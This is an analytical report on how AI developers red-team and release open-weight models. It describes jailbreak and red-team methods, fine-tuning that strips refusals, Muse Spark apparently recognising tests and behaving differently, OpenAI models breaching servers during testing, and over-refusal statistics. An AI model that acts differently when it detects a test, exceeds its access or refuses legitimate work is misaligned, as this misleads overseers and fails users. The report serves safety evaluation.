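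That makes the commercial explanation more plausible, but there is little direct evidence for it. Low revenue alone can't explain why testing later narrowed, because Gemma 2 was also free to download and Google paid for human studies of it. Google's references to development speed suggest that time was at least part of the reason, and Google may prioritize a flagship over a free model when assigning specialists. Google may also have become more confident in relying on Gemini's results as its framework developed.

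Computing costs don't justify leaving out the automated tests. Attempting each of the 12 hard hacking challenges 75 times would take 900 runs, and Google already has the challenges and software. This is a small job for a company that used 10,240 chips to pretrain Gemma 4 31B. Expert red-teaming and human studies cost far more, so reserving them for the strongest models is reasonable. Adversarial fine-tuning falls between the two in cost, but it is the test that open models most clearly need, and Google has published no such test for any generation of Gemma.

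## How Microsoft red-teams and retrains its Phi models

Google tested Gemma lightly partly because it had already tested Gemini, a stronger model built from the same research. Microsoft has no closed model whose test results could replace tests of its small open Phi models. It developed its large MAI models separately, and it also sells products that run on OpenAI's models. In March 2026, Microsoft added OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and its own Phi-4-reasoning-vision to Foundry, its platform for developers. OpenAI trains and tests the models Microsoft resells, but Microsoft has to train and test Phi and MAI itself.

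*Phi-3 Safety Post-Training* (Haider, Perez-Becker and colleagues, 2024) describes the "break-fix" cycle Microsoft uses for Phi. One team attacks the model, another retrains it on the failures, and the two repeat the process several times.

### The break-fix cycle

Microsoft released the first Phi-3 models in April 2024, with 3.8 to 14 billion parameters. The trainers first assembled safety data by taking public datasets, having GPT-4 rewrite answers in them, and adding their own examples to address faults the red team had reported.

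They mixed this data with ordinary examples and used the mix in two kinds of post-training. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate good answers. In direct preference optimisation, it learns from pairs of answers to favour the better one over the worse. The trainers then ran automated tests of safety and general quality on each version, and could change the data and retrain before passing a version on.

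Microsoft's AI Red Team, which works independently of the trainers, attacked candidate Phi models. The trainers used its findings and the test results to decide what data to build for the next round. Haider and colleagues found that repeating this cycle fixed many more problems than a single round of training typically can.

The red team imitated two kinds of user. A low-skilled user asks for harmful content directly. An intermediate user disguises the request with a simple code, copies a known jailbreak, or starts with innocent questions and gradually escalates. The team automated much of this with PyRIT, Microsoft's open-source attack software, which can have GPT-4 play the user over several turns. Staff checked the automated scores by hand.

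These imagined users only type prompts, but anyone with Phi's weights can also retrain the model. Haider and colleagues list subjects such as hate speech, violence, sexual content and phishing, but not biological or chemical weapons. The cycle should make Phi safer for ordinary users and for businesses that build on it, but it offers little protection against the kind of attacker OpenAI later simulated for gpt-oss.

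### Measured results

After several rounds of red-teaming and retraining, the Phi-3 models produced 75% less harmful content on average in response to the red team's prompts. This figure may overstate the improvement. Haider and colleagues don't say whether they kept these prompts separate from the ones that inspired the new training data, and a model can learn to refuse familiar attacks without resisting new ones equally well.

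Microsoft compares its Phi models with other models on an internal benchmark. A version of GPT-4 holds conversations with each model and grades the harm in its answers. *Phi-4 Technical Report* (Abdin, Eldan and colleagues, 2024) reports the results for Phi-4.

| Share of harmful answers | Phi-2 (2.7B) | Phi-3-medium (14B) | Phi-4 (14B) | Llama 3 (8B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 15.0% | 11.1% | 7.3% | 13.0% |
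| Continuing harmful text | 2.9% | 1.0% | 3.6% | 1.3% |
| Summarising harmful text | 14.4% | 11.2% | 10.2% | 8.2% |
| Reproducing protected text | 24.0% | 25.1% | 12.1% | 37.3% |

Phi-3-medium was roughly as safe as its rivals on this benchmark. The change from Phi-2 is much clearer on XSTest, which measures refusals. Phi-2 refused only 1.5% of harmful prompts, while Phi-3-medium refused 79.0%. But Phi-3-medium also refused 12.4% of harmless prompts, compared with 2.4% for Llama 3, which refused slightly more of the harmful ones. Haider and colleagues say Llama 3 "slightly outperforms" Phi-3-medium, but this understates the difference, since Phi-3-medium refused about five times as many harmless prompts.

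The cycle also left a known weakness. Fluent speakers tested Phi-3.5-MoE, a later model in the family, in English, Chinese, Spanish and Dutch. It typically refused direct requests and resisted common jailbreaks, but extended role-play led it to produce violent and sexual content, fake news and hate speech in all four languages.

### Changes after Phi-3

Microsoft used the same cycle for Phi-4, released in December 2024. The AI Red Team spent two weeks attacking the model, and the trainers did further safety training on the risky behaviours the team found. Phi-4 resisted jailbreaks better than Phi-3, but it continued harmful text more often than any other model in the comparison. These results call for some caution because GPT-4o graded Phi-4, while the Phi-3 paper lists GPT-4 as its grader.

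In one test, the red team used a program to search for strings of characters that break Phi-3-medium's refusals, then found that these strings didn't work on Phi-4. That result would be more reassuring for a closed model, because attackers can see inside Phi-4 and run the same search on it directly.

Microsoft took almost the same approach with the smaller Phi-4-Mini as with Phi-3, again using an independent red team, according to the *Phi-4-Mini Technical Report* (2025). The *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025) reports a minor safety regression from Phi-4 and modest gains in recognising toxic statements. It also warns that automated graders may struggle with the long chains of thought that reasoning models produce.

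Microsoft published much less about its safety work for Phi-4-reasoning-vision in March 2026 than it had for earlier Phi models. Aneja and colleagues trained the model to refuse harmful requests, using public safety datasets and internal examples, and ran automated red-teaming. They report failure rates of 1.4% for text prompts and 4.5% for prompts with images. They don't compare these rates with other models' or mention an independent red team. Such a team may still have tested the model, and its work would have been especially useful because the model failed about three times as often on prompts with images.

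Phi-4-reasoning-vision appears to be the newest Phi model. Aion Instruct, the small open model Microsoft released in November, doesn't have Phi in its name, so it is unclear whether Microsoft will continue Phi as a separate line.

### Synthetic training data

Most of Phi-4's training data is synthetic, meaning language models wrote it. Abdin and colleagues created 50 types of synthetic dataset, totalling about 400 billion tokens. They name GPT-4o as Phi-4's teacher. They also trained Phi-4 directly on filtered web pages, books and scientific papers, and used these as source material for the synthetic text.

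Training on synthetic data could make a model safer, because the developer chooses the subjects and the teacher model may refuse to write about weapons. Phi-4 also seems to have learned few obscure facts, which could keep it from reciting the details of a dangerous procedure. It scored 3.0 on SimpleQA, a test of factual recall, compared with 39.4 for GPT-4o, though part of the difference comes from training Phi-4 to decline questions it can't answer.

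But this is probably weaker protection than deliberate filtering. Microsoft selected source material for its reasoning and educational value, and included large collections of scientific papers such as PubMed Central. Phi-4 also reasons well for its size, so an attacker could supply the missing facts in the prompt, as O'Brien and colleagues did with their filtered models.

Because Phi is trained on synthetic data, it also inherits more from OpenAI's closed models than from Microsoft's own. Microsoft used no synthetic data in pretraining MAI-Thinking-1, its main closed reasoning model, and no distillation from other companies' models, according to Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026). The two model lines mainly share the AI Red Team and tools such as PyRIT.

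### What Microsoft leaves to developers

Haider and colleagues advise developers who build on Phi-3 to consider adding classifiers that screen inputs and outputs, and to fine-tune the model for their own safety needs. They recommend testing it in other languages, limiting conversation length, and manually checking any code it generates. They say developers should add safeguards to the application itself for medical, legal or other high-risk uses.

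This is sensible advice, since Microsoft can't know whether someone will use Phi in a game or a clinic. It also moves some of the cost of safety from Microsoft to its users. Large companies can afford classifiers and specialist testers, but a hobbyist probably won't add them, and Phi's MIT licence doesn't require it.

### Testing the closed MAI models

Microsoft has reported far more red-teaming for MAI-Thinking-1 than for any Phi model. Internal testers ran more than 2,170 attack scenarios, each 5 to 10 turns long, in 15 rounds. The AI Red Team and outside vendors then tested the model further. They found that it gave harmful answers in languages such as Yoruba and Khmer that it refused to give in English, so Microsoft added training data in those languages.

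Attacks in the highest-priority categories succeeded about 22% less often after these fixes, with a 44% drop for jailbreaks. These reductions aren't directly comparable with Phi-3's 75%, because Microsoft measured Phi-3 against a version without safety alignment, whereas the testers attacked successive versions of MAI-Thinking-1 during development. The finished model was about as resistant to jailbreaks as Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, though attacks that adapted to its answers still worked 26.8% of the time.

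Microsoft AI also trained the model by giving unsafe answers the lowest possible reward, however well written they were. The team had found that its general reward model gave 87.8% of policy-breaking answers a score of at least 3 out of 5, so averaging the scores could have rewarded harmful behaviour.

The report's one large omission is structured testing of dangerous capabilities, which it describes as "out of scope for this release", even though, according to Thurrott's *Build 2026* (2026), Microsoft said the model matched Claude Opus 4.6 on a coding benchmark. Openness therefore can't fully explain why Phi lacks such results. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), an outside assessment, had already faulted Microsoft for reporting no results on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks in its Phi-4 report.

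Microsoft has since drafted a code of conduct that would bar its MAI models from resisting shutdown or hiding their reasoning, as Bishop (2026) reports in *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown*. The 37-page draft should guide development from 2027, according to Revell (2026) in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*.

### Which models Microsoft's framework covers

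Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025) originally tracked three dangerous abilities: helping with weapons of mass destruction, carrying out cyberattacks, and doing expert work autonomously. The current version (2026) adds loss of human control and harmful manipulation, but sets no thresholds for these yet.

Under the framework, Microsoft first checks a model's general abilities, such as scientific reasoning and software engineering. If the model has frontier abilities, Microsoft assesses it more deeply, and testers may fine-tune it to bring out dangerous skills. Microsoft rates each risk as low, medium, high or critical, and must reduce any high or critical risk to medium or below before release.

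The first check is compulsory for models that fall under the frontier rules of laws such as the EU AI Act and California's frontier AI law. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and California's law starts at 10²⁶. Multiplying six by the parameters in use and the training tokens gives a rough total for each model:

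- Phi-4: 6 × 14 billion × 10 trillion ≈ 8.4 × 10²³
- MAI-Thinking-1: 6 × 34.7 billion × 33.55 trillion ≈ 7.0 × 10²⁴

By this estimate, Phi-4 used about a twelfth of the EU threshold. A model of its size would have to train on about 119 trillion tokens to reach it. MAI-Thinking-1 reached about 70% of the threshold before reinforcement learning, which may or may not have pushed it past. This could explain why Microsoft left out the dangerous-capability tests, but neither the framework nor the MAI report confirms this or rules it out.

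A Phi model could also qualify through fine-tuning. Microsoft runs the first check when it fine-tunes a model with more than a third of the computing used to train the original. For Phi-4, that threshold would be about 2.8 × 10²³ operations, which is unusually large for fine-tuning, so Phi will normally fall outside the framework. It will instead fall under Microsoft's general AI governance programme, which includes a central review before release, according to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report*.

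One rule in the framework would suit open models. Microsoft must repeat a model's deep assessment if the risk changes materially, for example because people can now fine-tune the model. Publishing the weights lets everyone do that, but the rule doesn't cover a model that never had a first assessment.

### The small-model argument

Microsoft argued in 2024 that Phi-3 would not add meaningful risk because larger, more advanced models were already available. This was reasonable at the time, since Phi-3's 14-billion-parameter version scored 31.2% on the GPQA science questions, where guessing gives 25%.

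Small models have improved quickly since then, so a low parameter count is no longer good evidence that a model is harmless. Phi-4, with the same number of parameters, scored 56.1% eight months later. That was higher than the 50.6% of GPT-4o, a closed model for which OpenAI had filtered out weapons knowledge. By 2026 Gemma 4 31B had reached 84.3%, and even the phone-sized Gemma 4 outscored Phi-3's 14-billion-parameter version. According to VentureBeat, Microsoft promotes Phi-4-reasoning-vision as matching or beating systems many times its size.

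A more convincing argument is that Phi is weaker than other open models. An attacker can download Muse Spark Open or Kimi K3.1 Pro, and would have little reason to choose Phi unless computing hardware was the main constraint. Science scores are also a poor guide to how well a model can help with practical laboratory work.

This argument needs checking for each model, because specialised training can make a cheap model very strong in one field. Microsoft AI reports that its closed MAI Cyber 2 Flash beats GPT-6 Astra on a cybersecurity benchmark at less than 2% of the cost per task. One benchmark doesn't show that it is as dangerous as Astra, which OpenAI rated Critical. But if Microsoft published the weights of a small model with similar skills, the risk would not be apparent from the model's size or training compute.

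Microsoft can reasonably skip expensive studies with human participants for a 15-billion-parameter model, but publishing no weapons results is harder to justify. Google tested Gemma 3 with multiple-choice questions about weapons. Microsoft could do the same for Phi at little cost, then repeat the test after fine-tuning the model to stop refusing requests.

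## How Meta decides which models to open

Microsoft developed Phi and MAI separately, so the safety of one is little evidence of the safety of the other. Meta's open and closed models are much more closely related. In October 2026, Meta openly released a version of Muse Spark, a model series it had previously kept closed. That April, it had rated the first Muse Spark as probably high-risk in chemistry and biology before safeguards were applied. Some of those safeguards ran on Meta's servers, so they don't work on a downloaded copy.

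### From Llama to Muse Spark Open

Meta's strongest released models used to be its open Llama models. The last generation, Llama 4, came out in April 2025. That July, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote in a letter about superintelligence that the company would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". He also wrote that Meta had begun to see its AI systems improve themselves, though slowly. The Decoder took the letter to mean that Meta probably wouldn't release its most advanced models the way it had released Llama.

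Meta launched Muse Spark, a closed model, on 8 April 2026 to run its Meta AI assistant. Fortune (2026) reports Meta's claim that its new training methods could match Llama 4 Maverick with less than a tenth of the computing. Meta returned to open releases on 10 August with the much smaller Muse Glimmer. When it launched Muse Spark 1.3 in early September, it would not say whether it would publish the weights (Constantin, 2026, *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*).

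On 15 October Meta published Muse Spark Open, an 816-billion-parameter version of Muse Spark 1.2, which it had released in August. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026), written by a team at Meta, reports that the open model shares a base model with Muse Spark 1.3. Meta kept the stronger Muse Wonder closed.

Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, said that security and performance are the reasons the company generally doesn't open its most advanced technology (Kitson, 2026, *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*). The performance reason may be commercial. Meta now publishes models that are somewhat behind its best.

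| Model | Released | Weights | Chemical and biological risk | Cybersecurity risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark | 8 April 2026 | Closed | Probably high before safeguards | Moderate or lower |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | July 2026 | Closed | High not ruled out before safeguards | High not ruled out before safeguards |
| Muse Glimmer | 10 August 2026 | Open | Moderate or lower | Moderate or lower, inferred from Muse Spark |
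| Muse Spark Open | 15 October 2026 | Open | Met release thresholds | Met release thresholds |

The ratings come from Meta's own documents, including Meta (2026) for Muse Spark 1.1 and the *Muse Glimmer 30B* model card. The decision to publish Muse Glimmer was fairly easy because Meta rated it moderate or lower in every area. Muse Spark Open was a harder decision because related closed models had become more worrying between April and July. By July, Meta could no longer rule out high risk in cybersecurity either.

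### The release process

Meta published the second version of its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* alongside Muse Spark. It applies to open models, closed models and models available through a controlled interface, according to Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026). The framework covers chemical and biological weapons, cybersecurity, and loss of control, where people lose the ability to direct or shut down an AI system.

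Under the framework, Meta decides early in development how it plans to release a model. The options are internal use, limited deployment, controlled deployment to a small share of users, closed release and open release. The planned release affects which tests the model has to pass. Meta also picks a "reference class" of comparable models, from Meta and other companies, and tests them too.

Meta then tests the model, usually before adding safeguards, and gives it one of three ratings:

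- **Moderate or lower:** the model could not substantially contribute to any of the listed routes to catastrophe.
- **High:** releasing the model could substantially contribute to one of them.
- **Critical:** developing the model further could do so, or the model would make an otherwise impossible attack possible and Meta could not reduce that risk in the planned release.

Meta can release a model rated high or critical only if safeguards reduce the risk to moderate or lower. It has to check that the safeguards work, then judge the remaining risk. It must publish a report for every frontier release, closed or open, and update the report if opening a closed model materially changes the risk.

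The framework requires tougher tests for an open release. When Meta checks a closed model's safeguards, it assumes attackers can only send prompts, including automated jailbreaks. For open weights, it also considers attackers who can train the model further. Before publishing weights, Meta promises to train the model in the dangerous fields to estimate the upper limit of its abilities. This is essentially the malicious fine-tuning that OpenAI did for gpt-oss. Google's and Microsoft's frameworks don't require it.

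To rate a model's cybersecurity risk, testers start with simple hacking puzzles and give the model ten attempts at each. If its success rate stays below 75% in every category, Meta rates it moderate or lower. Otherwise, Meta provisionally rates it high and tests it on realistic attacks. The high rating becomes final if, for example, the model breaks into a simulated corporate network from start to finish without setting off standard defences, or develops a working attack on a critical flaw in popular software.

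Testers give a model suitable tools before measuring its risk, and they also fine-tune it if its weights will be open. The same model might therefore be rated moderate risk as a closed product but high risk as an open one, so Meta can't simply reuse the closed rating for an open release.

### How Meta made Muse Spark safe enough to release

Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* says the model got its high rating in chemistry and biology because it did too well on the tests for Meta to rule out that it could help someone build a weapon, though Meta hadn't shown that it could. The framework's tests are meant to be sensitive enough to show that a danger is absent, so Meta treats an uncertain result as a reason for a higher rating.

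Muse Spark was strong at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, the area where gpt-oss had been weakest. It scored 87.3% on ProtocolQA, compared with 77.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and 89.9% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. OpenAI's case for releasing gpt-oss had depended heavily on that model's weakness in this area, so Meta could hardly have made the same case for Muse Spark.

Meta used three kinds of safeguards to reduce the risk to moderate or lower. The model refused dangerous requests, automated systems detected and deterred people who persistently tried to misuse it, and Meta monitored possible attackers over longer periods. When someone runs Muse Spark Open privately, only the refusals still apply, and that person can try to remove them.

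The deployed system refused or answered safely in 98.0% of its responses to BioTIER, a test of requests that could support biological weapons development. The figure for chemical agents was 99.4%. Both figures include any effect of the product's filters, so they may overstate how often the model would refuse if someone ran the weights without them.

Meta tested cyber misuse separately on the model alone and on Meta AI, which has additional protections. Attempts to get help with cyber misuse succeeded 9.0% of the time against the model and 8.2% against Meta AI, so the product's filters stopped only about one in eleven of the attacks that got past the model. That is encouraging for an open release, because most of the protection came from the model itself. But the test measured individual attacks, and monitoring is most useful against people who try repeatedly.

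Muse Spark did worse on other tests. Attackers who adapted their prompts over several turns got it to give answers that broke Meta's content policy in 44.6% of cases, compared with 37.6% for GPT-5.4 and 31.7% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. On AgentHarm, which tests whether a model will carry out harmful tasks using tools, Muse Spark complied 26.0% of the time, compared with about 10% and 8% for the other two.

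In April, Meta regarded most of its agent tests as preparation for future products, because many of the attacks needed outside tools that Meta AI users couldn't connect. That reason doesn't apply to Muse Spark Open. According to PyTorch, Meta built the model to browse the web, operate computers and coordinate other agents, and people who download it can connect whatever tools they like. The scores on these tests are among the most useful results to compare between the two models, and the added safety training may have improved them.

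The refusal scores also may not reflect ordinary behaviour. Apollo Research found that Muse Spark recognised tests more often than any other model it had examined. Meta then found that this affected behaviour in 3 of 20 evaluations, none of them related to dangerous abilities or the launch decision. The problem mainly affected tests whose materials were public. Meta keeps some of its refusal and danger tests away from the people who train the model, which should help.

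### The pass mark for biological requests

Meta requires any model rated above moderate to refuse dangerous biological requests reliably. For example, its framework sets a minimum of 80% refusals or safe answers on BioTIER, and 40% under a typical set of attacks such as jailbreaks. Muse Spark easily passed the 80% minimum. In Meta's own tests, two competing flagship models, GPT-5.4 (75.4%) and Gemini 3.1 Pro (59.2%), scored below it.

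The 40% mark is much more lenient, and its wording can be read two ways. It could mean that the model must resist every attack in the set on 40% of requests, so at least one attack could succeed on the other 60%. Or it could mean that the model must resist each attack 40% of the time. With five attacks that succeed independently, the model would then resist all of them on only 0.4⁵, or about 1%, of requests. Real attacks tend to succeed on the same requests, so the actual figure would be higher.

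Such a low refusal rate can be adequate for a closed model with monitoring, yet nearly worthless without it. In a hypothetical case, an attacker needs answers to 20 dangerous questions, each attempt succeeds 60% of the time, and monitoring detects one attempt in ten. The attacker needs about 33 attempts, and the chance that all of them go undetected is 0.9³³, or about 3%. On a private copy, nobody monitors the attempts, so the attacker can keep trying and will eventually get all 20 answers.

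Neither mark is much use once someone retrains the model. Wallace and colleagues removed nearly all of gpt-oss's refusals, and a model that starts at 98% could presumably lose nearly all of its refusals too. A better criterion for open weights would be how much the model can help an attacker after it stops refusing, or how much retraining it takes to make it stop. In its framework, Meta promises to train models in dangerous fields before publishing them, which would measure the first of these. Meta also reserves the right to raise the marks where the type of release increases the risk, as an open release clearly does.

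At two bytes per parameter, the weights of a model this large take up about 1.6 terabytes, which requires 21 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Light fine-tuning needs somewhat more memory than this. Retraining all the weights by common methods takes about 16 bytes per parameter, or more than 160 such chips. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, light fine-tuning would cost roughly $1,000 a day and full retraining roughly $8,000.

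These costs would put off casual users, but they are small for an attacker with the seven-figure budget OpenAI imagined. Meta also made customisation easier by supporting fine-tuning and reinforcement learning for Muse Spark Open in its TorchTitan software from the day of release.

### What could have justified opening Muse Spark

Meta's framework appears to rule out publishing a model that is rated high before safeguards, because that rating requires tighter control over access to the weights to prevent theft and tampering. Google's framework makes an exception for open releases, but Meta's does not. It lets security depend on the type of release only for models rated moderate or lower.

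To explain why it could open a version of Muse Spark, Meta cites only the additional safety post-training and the fact that the model met its thresholds. Its announcement doesn't give the model's rating before safeguards or mention any attempt to retrain the model to cause harm. Under the April rules, the evaluation report Meta has promised should cover both.

Meta emphasises the additional training as its explanation. PyTorch describes the purpose of this training as making the model more robust against misuse "as a standalone model without system guardrails". This is useful because many people will run the model as released and can't be assumed to install filters, so the model itself has to refuse more reliably. But the stated purpose is to make up for missing filters, which is different from making the refusals survive retraining, and under the April framework Meta should have tested both.

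Results for the full model may not apply to the compressed copies that many people use. The company Unsloth offers compressed versions in *Muse-Spark-Open-816B-A42B-GGUF*, including one that uses roughly four bits per weight. Models with fewer parameters have sometimes stopped refusing requests they previously refused when compressed this far.

Another possibility is that Meta removed dangerous knowledge from the open model. Meta says it filters the training data for Muse Spark in general. It can't have filtered the main training data for the open model alone, because Muse Spark Open has the same base model as the closed Muse Spark 1.3. Meta could still have used something like circuit breaking in post-training to make the knowledge harder to reach, but fine-tuning can quickly undo that.

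Meta may also have changed its rating. It gave the April rating because it could not rule out danger, so better evidence could have lowered the rating without any change in the model. For example, Meta could have run a study and found that the model gives people little help with laboratory work. It also had about two months of experience with Muse Spark 1.2 as a closed product, and the framework requires its reports to include evidence from such earlier use. Meta can learn from live traffic how people try to misuse a model, but not what they could do after retraining it.

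Meta may have changed the thresholds themselves. Between April and October, it renamed its rules the Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework. The new name doesn't imply weaker rules, but if Meta also changed how the rules treat open weights, "met the thresholds" would mean something different in October than in April.

Marginal risk may also have mattered. Meta compared the first Muse Spark with three unnamed open models on tests of high-risk bottlenecks, the difficult steps that usually keep attackers from making a working weapon.

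| Bottleneck | Muse Spark | Best of three open models |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical threats | 66.7 | 53.3 |
| Biological threats | 50.0 | 56.3 |
| Carrying out an attack | 92.0 | 92.0 |

One open model scored highest among the three in every row. So in April, anyone could already download a model that matched or beat Muse Spark on two of the three bottlenecks. Open models have improved since then, so Meta could reasonably argue that publishing Muse Spark Open added little biological danger. The argument is weaker for chemistry, where Muse Spark was well ahead.

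However, the April framework doesn't clearly allow this argument. Meta includes an outcome only if people could not already bring it about "without access to general-purpose AI". Because Meta compares against a world without such AI, the existence of another dangerous open model wouldn't make a new one acceptable. Meta tests the reference class to provide context. This baseline is stricter than the reasoning OpenAI and Google have used, and it avoids the problem of many small increases in risk adding up to a large one.

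The explanation is probably a combination of the extra training and a lower or differently defined risk rating. Under the April rules, the training alone would not be enough unless it held up against retraining, and no published method has reliably achieved that for a model's refusals. The important result in Meta's documents would be the risk rating of a version of Muse Spark Open trained to stop refusing. If that version was still rated moderate or lower, the release followed the framework and the extra training was an added precaution. If Meta never made such a version, it relied on safeguards that its own framework expects attackers to remove.

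### Who decides, and who does the safety work

Wang has two roles in these decisions. In August 2025 Meta split its AI division, Meta Superintelligence Labs, into four teams. Wang led TBD Lab, the team that develops the company's main language models, according to Built In's *Inside Meta Superintelligence Labs*. As chief AI officer, Wang also oversees safety testing, approves releases and makes sure the Director of Alignment and Risk has enough staff and computing time.

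The director can also ask for more tests or safeguards. Employees can report breaches of the framework anonymously, and the board oversees compliance. But the person responsible for building competitive models has the final say over whether they are safe to release, and controls the resources of the person who checks them. This arrangement would matter most in a close case like Muse Spark Open, where the company had much to gain from publishing the model.

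Meta still had dedicated safety staff after the reorganisation. The Muse Spark report lists two groups as its authors, one covering preparedness, red-teaming and alignment, and the other AI security. The same groups wrote the July report on Muse Spark 1.1. Meta doesn't appear to have published how many people work in them, so it is unclear whether the safety staff grew or shrank in the reorganisation, or how much of their time went to the open model.

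The reports suggest that these teams worked on a broad range of problems. For Muse Spark, they tested weapons knowledge, hacking, sabotage, deception and resistance to jailbreaks, and brought in outside testers. Meta could have reused much of this for Muse Spark Open, but the retraining needed to find the open model's upper limits and the added safety training would have been new work.

### The argument that openness improves safety

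Meta argues that publishing models makes AI safer as well as more widely available. In *The Future is for Everyone*, the company says that superintelligence should be distributed widely rather than centralised, because a few companies or governments could gain too much power if only they controlled the strongest AI. Kitson reports that Zuckerberg made a similar point on a podcast, suggesting that it could be dangerous if competitors kept their most powerful models secret.

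Meta weakens this argument by keeping Muse Wonder secret in the same way, since an older open model only partly balances the power of a stronger closed one. Another reason Wang has given for openness is to keep the centre of open AI development in the United States. Wang expects developers in China to use Muse Spark Open and welcomes this. That may be good for American influence, but it isn't a reason to think the model is safe.

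The case for outside inspection is stronger. Meta expects independent testing of its published models to improve how the whole field evaluates risk. Such testing could help with problems like Muse Spark's tendency to recognise tests. Researchers with the weights can examine the model's internal activity for signs that it has noticed a test, even when its answer doesn't mention this. They can also repeat the work without asking Meta's permission.

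Some of this benefit doesn't require publication. Apollo found the problem while Muse Spark was still closed, and Meta could give selected researchers access to the weights. They would be a smaller group, though, and less independent because Meta would choose them.

Critics reply that inspection can't undo a release. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* points out that copies spread quickly and that removing a model's protections takes little expertise or money. Open models trailed closed ones by about 15% in performance when the article was published, and it warns that the stakes will rise as they catch up.

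Meta accepts part of this criticism. For a model with dangerous hacking skills, Meta would consider giving access first to defenders, such as large software companies, widely used open-source projects and security services. This would let them find and fix flaws before attackers had the same tool. Publishing the weights gives both sides the model at once. Defenders then have to get fixes installed on every affected system, while attackers may need only one unfixed flaw.

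## Safety work at Alibaba, Mistral and xAI

Mistral has come close to giving defenders a model before everyone else, which Meta would only consider doing. On 6 October 2026, Mistral opened a preview of Mistral Large 4. It planned to publish the weights after about three weeks of testing with developers, cybersecurity leaders and government authorities, according to *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk’, a 1-trillion parameter text output model* (Franzen, 2026). It published the weights on 29 October. Large 4 is Mistral's flagship, whereas Alibaba and xAI currently keep their flagships closed.

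Public information on the three companies' safety work is patchy. Where the table has "unclear", the company may still have done the work or published a document about it.

| | Alibaba | Mistral | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open model | Qwen3.8-Max, August 2026 | Large 4, October 2026 | Grok 2.5, opened August 2025 |
| Closed model | Qwen4-Max, November 2026 | Medium 3, May 2025 (there may be newer ones) | Grok 4.7, September 2026 |
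| Safety training | Qwen4-Max: against weapons risks, with attack data removed | Large 4: refusal of malicious hacking requests | Earlier closed Grok 4 models: refusal of harmful requests |
| Dangerous-ability tests | Unclear | Large 4: finding and reproducing security flaws | Grok 4 Fast: abilities with both harmful and harmless uses |
| Outside testers | A rival AI company, on another open Qwen model | Security companies, on Large 4 before the weights came out | Unclear |
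| Safety framework | Unclear | Unclear | Published, December 2025 |
| Safety document at release | Unclear | Unclear | Missing for Grok 4, which got one later |

### Mistral's open flagship

Mistral both publishes Large 4 and sells access to it, so making the open model safer also improves a product that earns money. The usual reason to expect less spending on an open model is that free downloads bring in little money, and this applies less to Large 4 than to Gemma or Phi.

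Mistral reports that its open model Large 4 refused 96.6% of malicious hacking requests, averaged over the relevant prompts in three public tests. The preview version, which Mistral had kept on its servers, refused 95%, though a difference of under two points could easily be noise. Among other open models, Kimi K3 refused 94%, GLM-5.3 87%, Gemma 4 31B 84% and DeepSeek-V4-Pro 51%.

Mistral's results are for the model as released, and fine-tuning could remove its refusals. An attacker may not need to fine-tune it, though. Mistral wants the model to help defenders reproduce and patch security flaws, and someone who plans to exploit a flaw can claim to be a defender and ask for the same help. Openly malicious prompts don't test how the model responds to that kind of request.

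The preview period was also less useful as a safety check because Mistral kept training the model. *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that three more weeks of reinforcement learning raised the model's score on a test of coding agents from 28% to 41%. Unless Mistral gave the testers newer versions along the way, they tested a noticeably weaker model than the one it published.

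Some of the outside testing measured usefulness more than danger. For example, the consultancy Booz Allen tested how well Large 4 found vulnerabilities in source code and was pleased with the results. This skill is valuable to both defenders and attackers, so a high score could be evidence of danger as well as usefulness. It is not known what the government authorities tested or whether they could have stopped the release.

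The case for the release is stronger on marginal risk, because an attacker who wanted an open model for finding flaws already had better choices. On an Artificial Analysis index of finding, reproducing and patching flaws, Large 4 scored 51%, behind the open models DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (57%) and MiMo-V2.6-Pro (56%). Those scores don't support the claim by Pierre Stock, Mistral's vice president of science, that Large 4 is the best open-weight model for cybersecurity.

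Stock also argues that defenders need open models because closed ones refuse legitimate security work. In July 2026, OpenAI models breached Hugging Face's servers during testing. Nolan reports that Hugging Face's staff first tried to respond with Anthropic's closed Opus and Fable models, but these refused much of the work, so the staff switched to an open model from Z.ai. Strict safeguards do hinder defenders, though a closed developer could reduce the problem by vetting them in advance. If a developer instead publishes a model that refuses less, intruders can use it too.

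Large 4 can't be compared fairly with Medium 3, the closed Mistral model in the table. Medium 3 is seventeen months older, and Mistral may have improved its safety work over that time for reasons unrelated to openness.

### Mistral's duties under EU law

Mistral is also subject to European rules on systemic risk, which apply to open and closed models. Large 4 is probably big enough to fall under them. Franzen reports that Mistral trained it for about two months on 4,000 Nvidia Grace Blackwell chips. Each of these can do at most about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second at a precision commonly used for training. If Mistral achieved a third of that speed, the total would be:

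4,000 chips × 5.2 million seconds × 2.5 × 10¹⁵ × ⅓ ≈ 1.7 × 10²⁵ operations

This estimate is above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ and about two and a half times the estimate for Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1. Large 4 would fall below the threshold only if the chips averaged less than about a fifth of their top speed, which would be fairly slow but is possible.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of models above the threshold to assess and reduce systemic risks. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that the Act is vague about what this involves. Open-source models are exempt from some documentation duties, but not if they pose systemic risk, so publishing the weights of such a model wouldn't excuse Mistral from the safety work.

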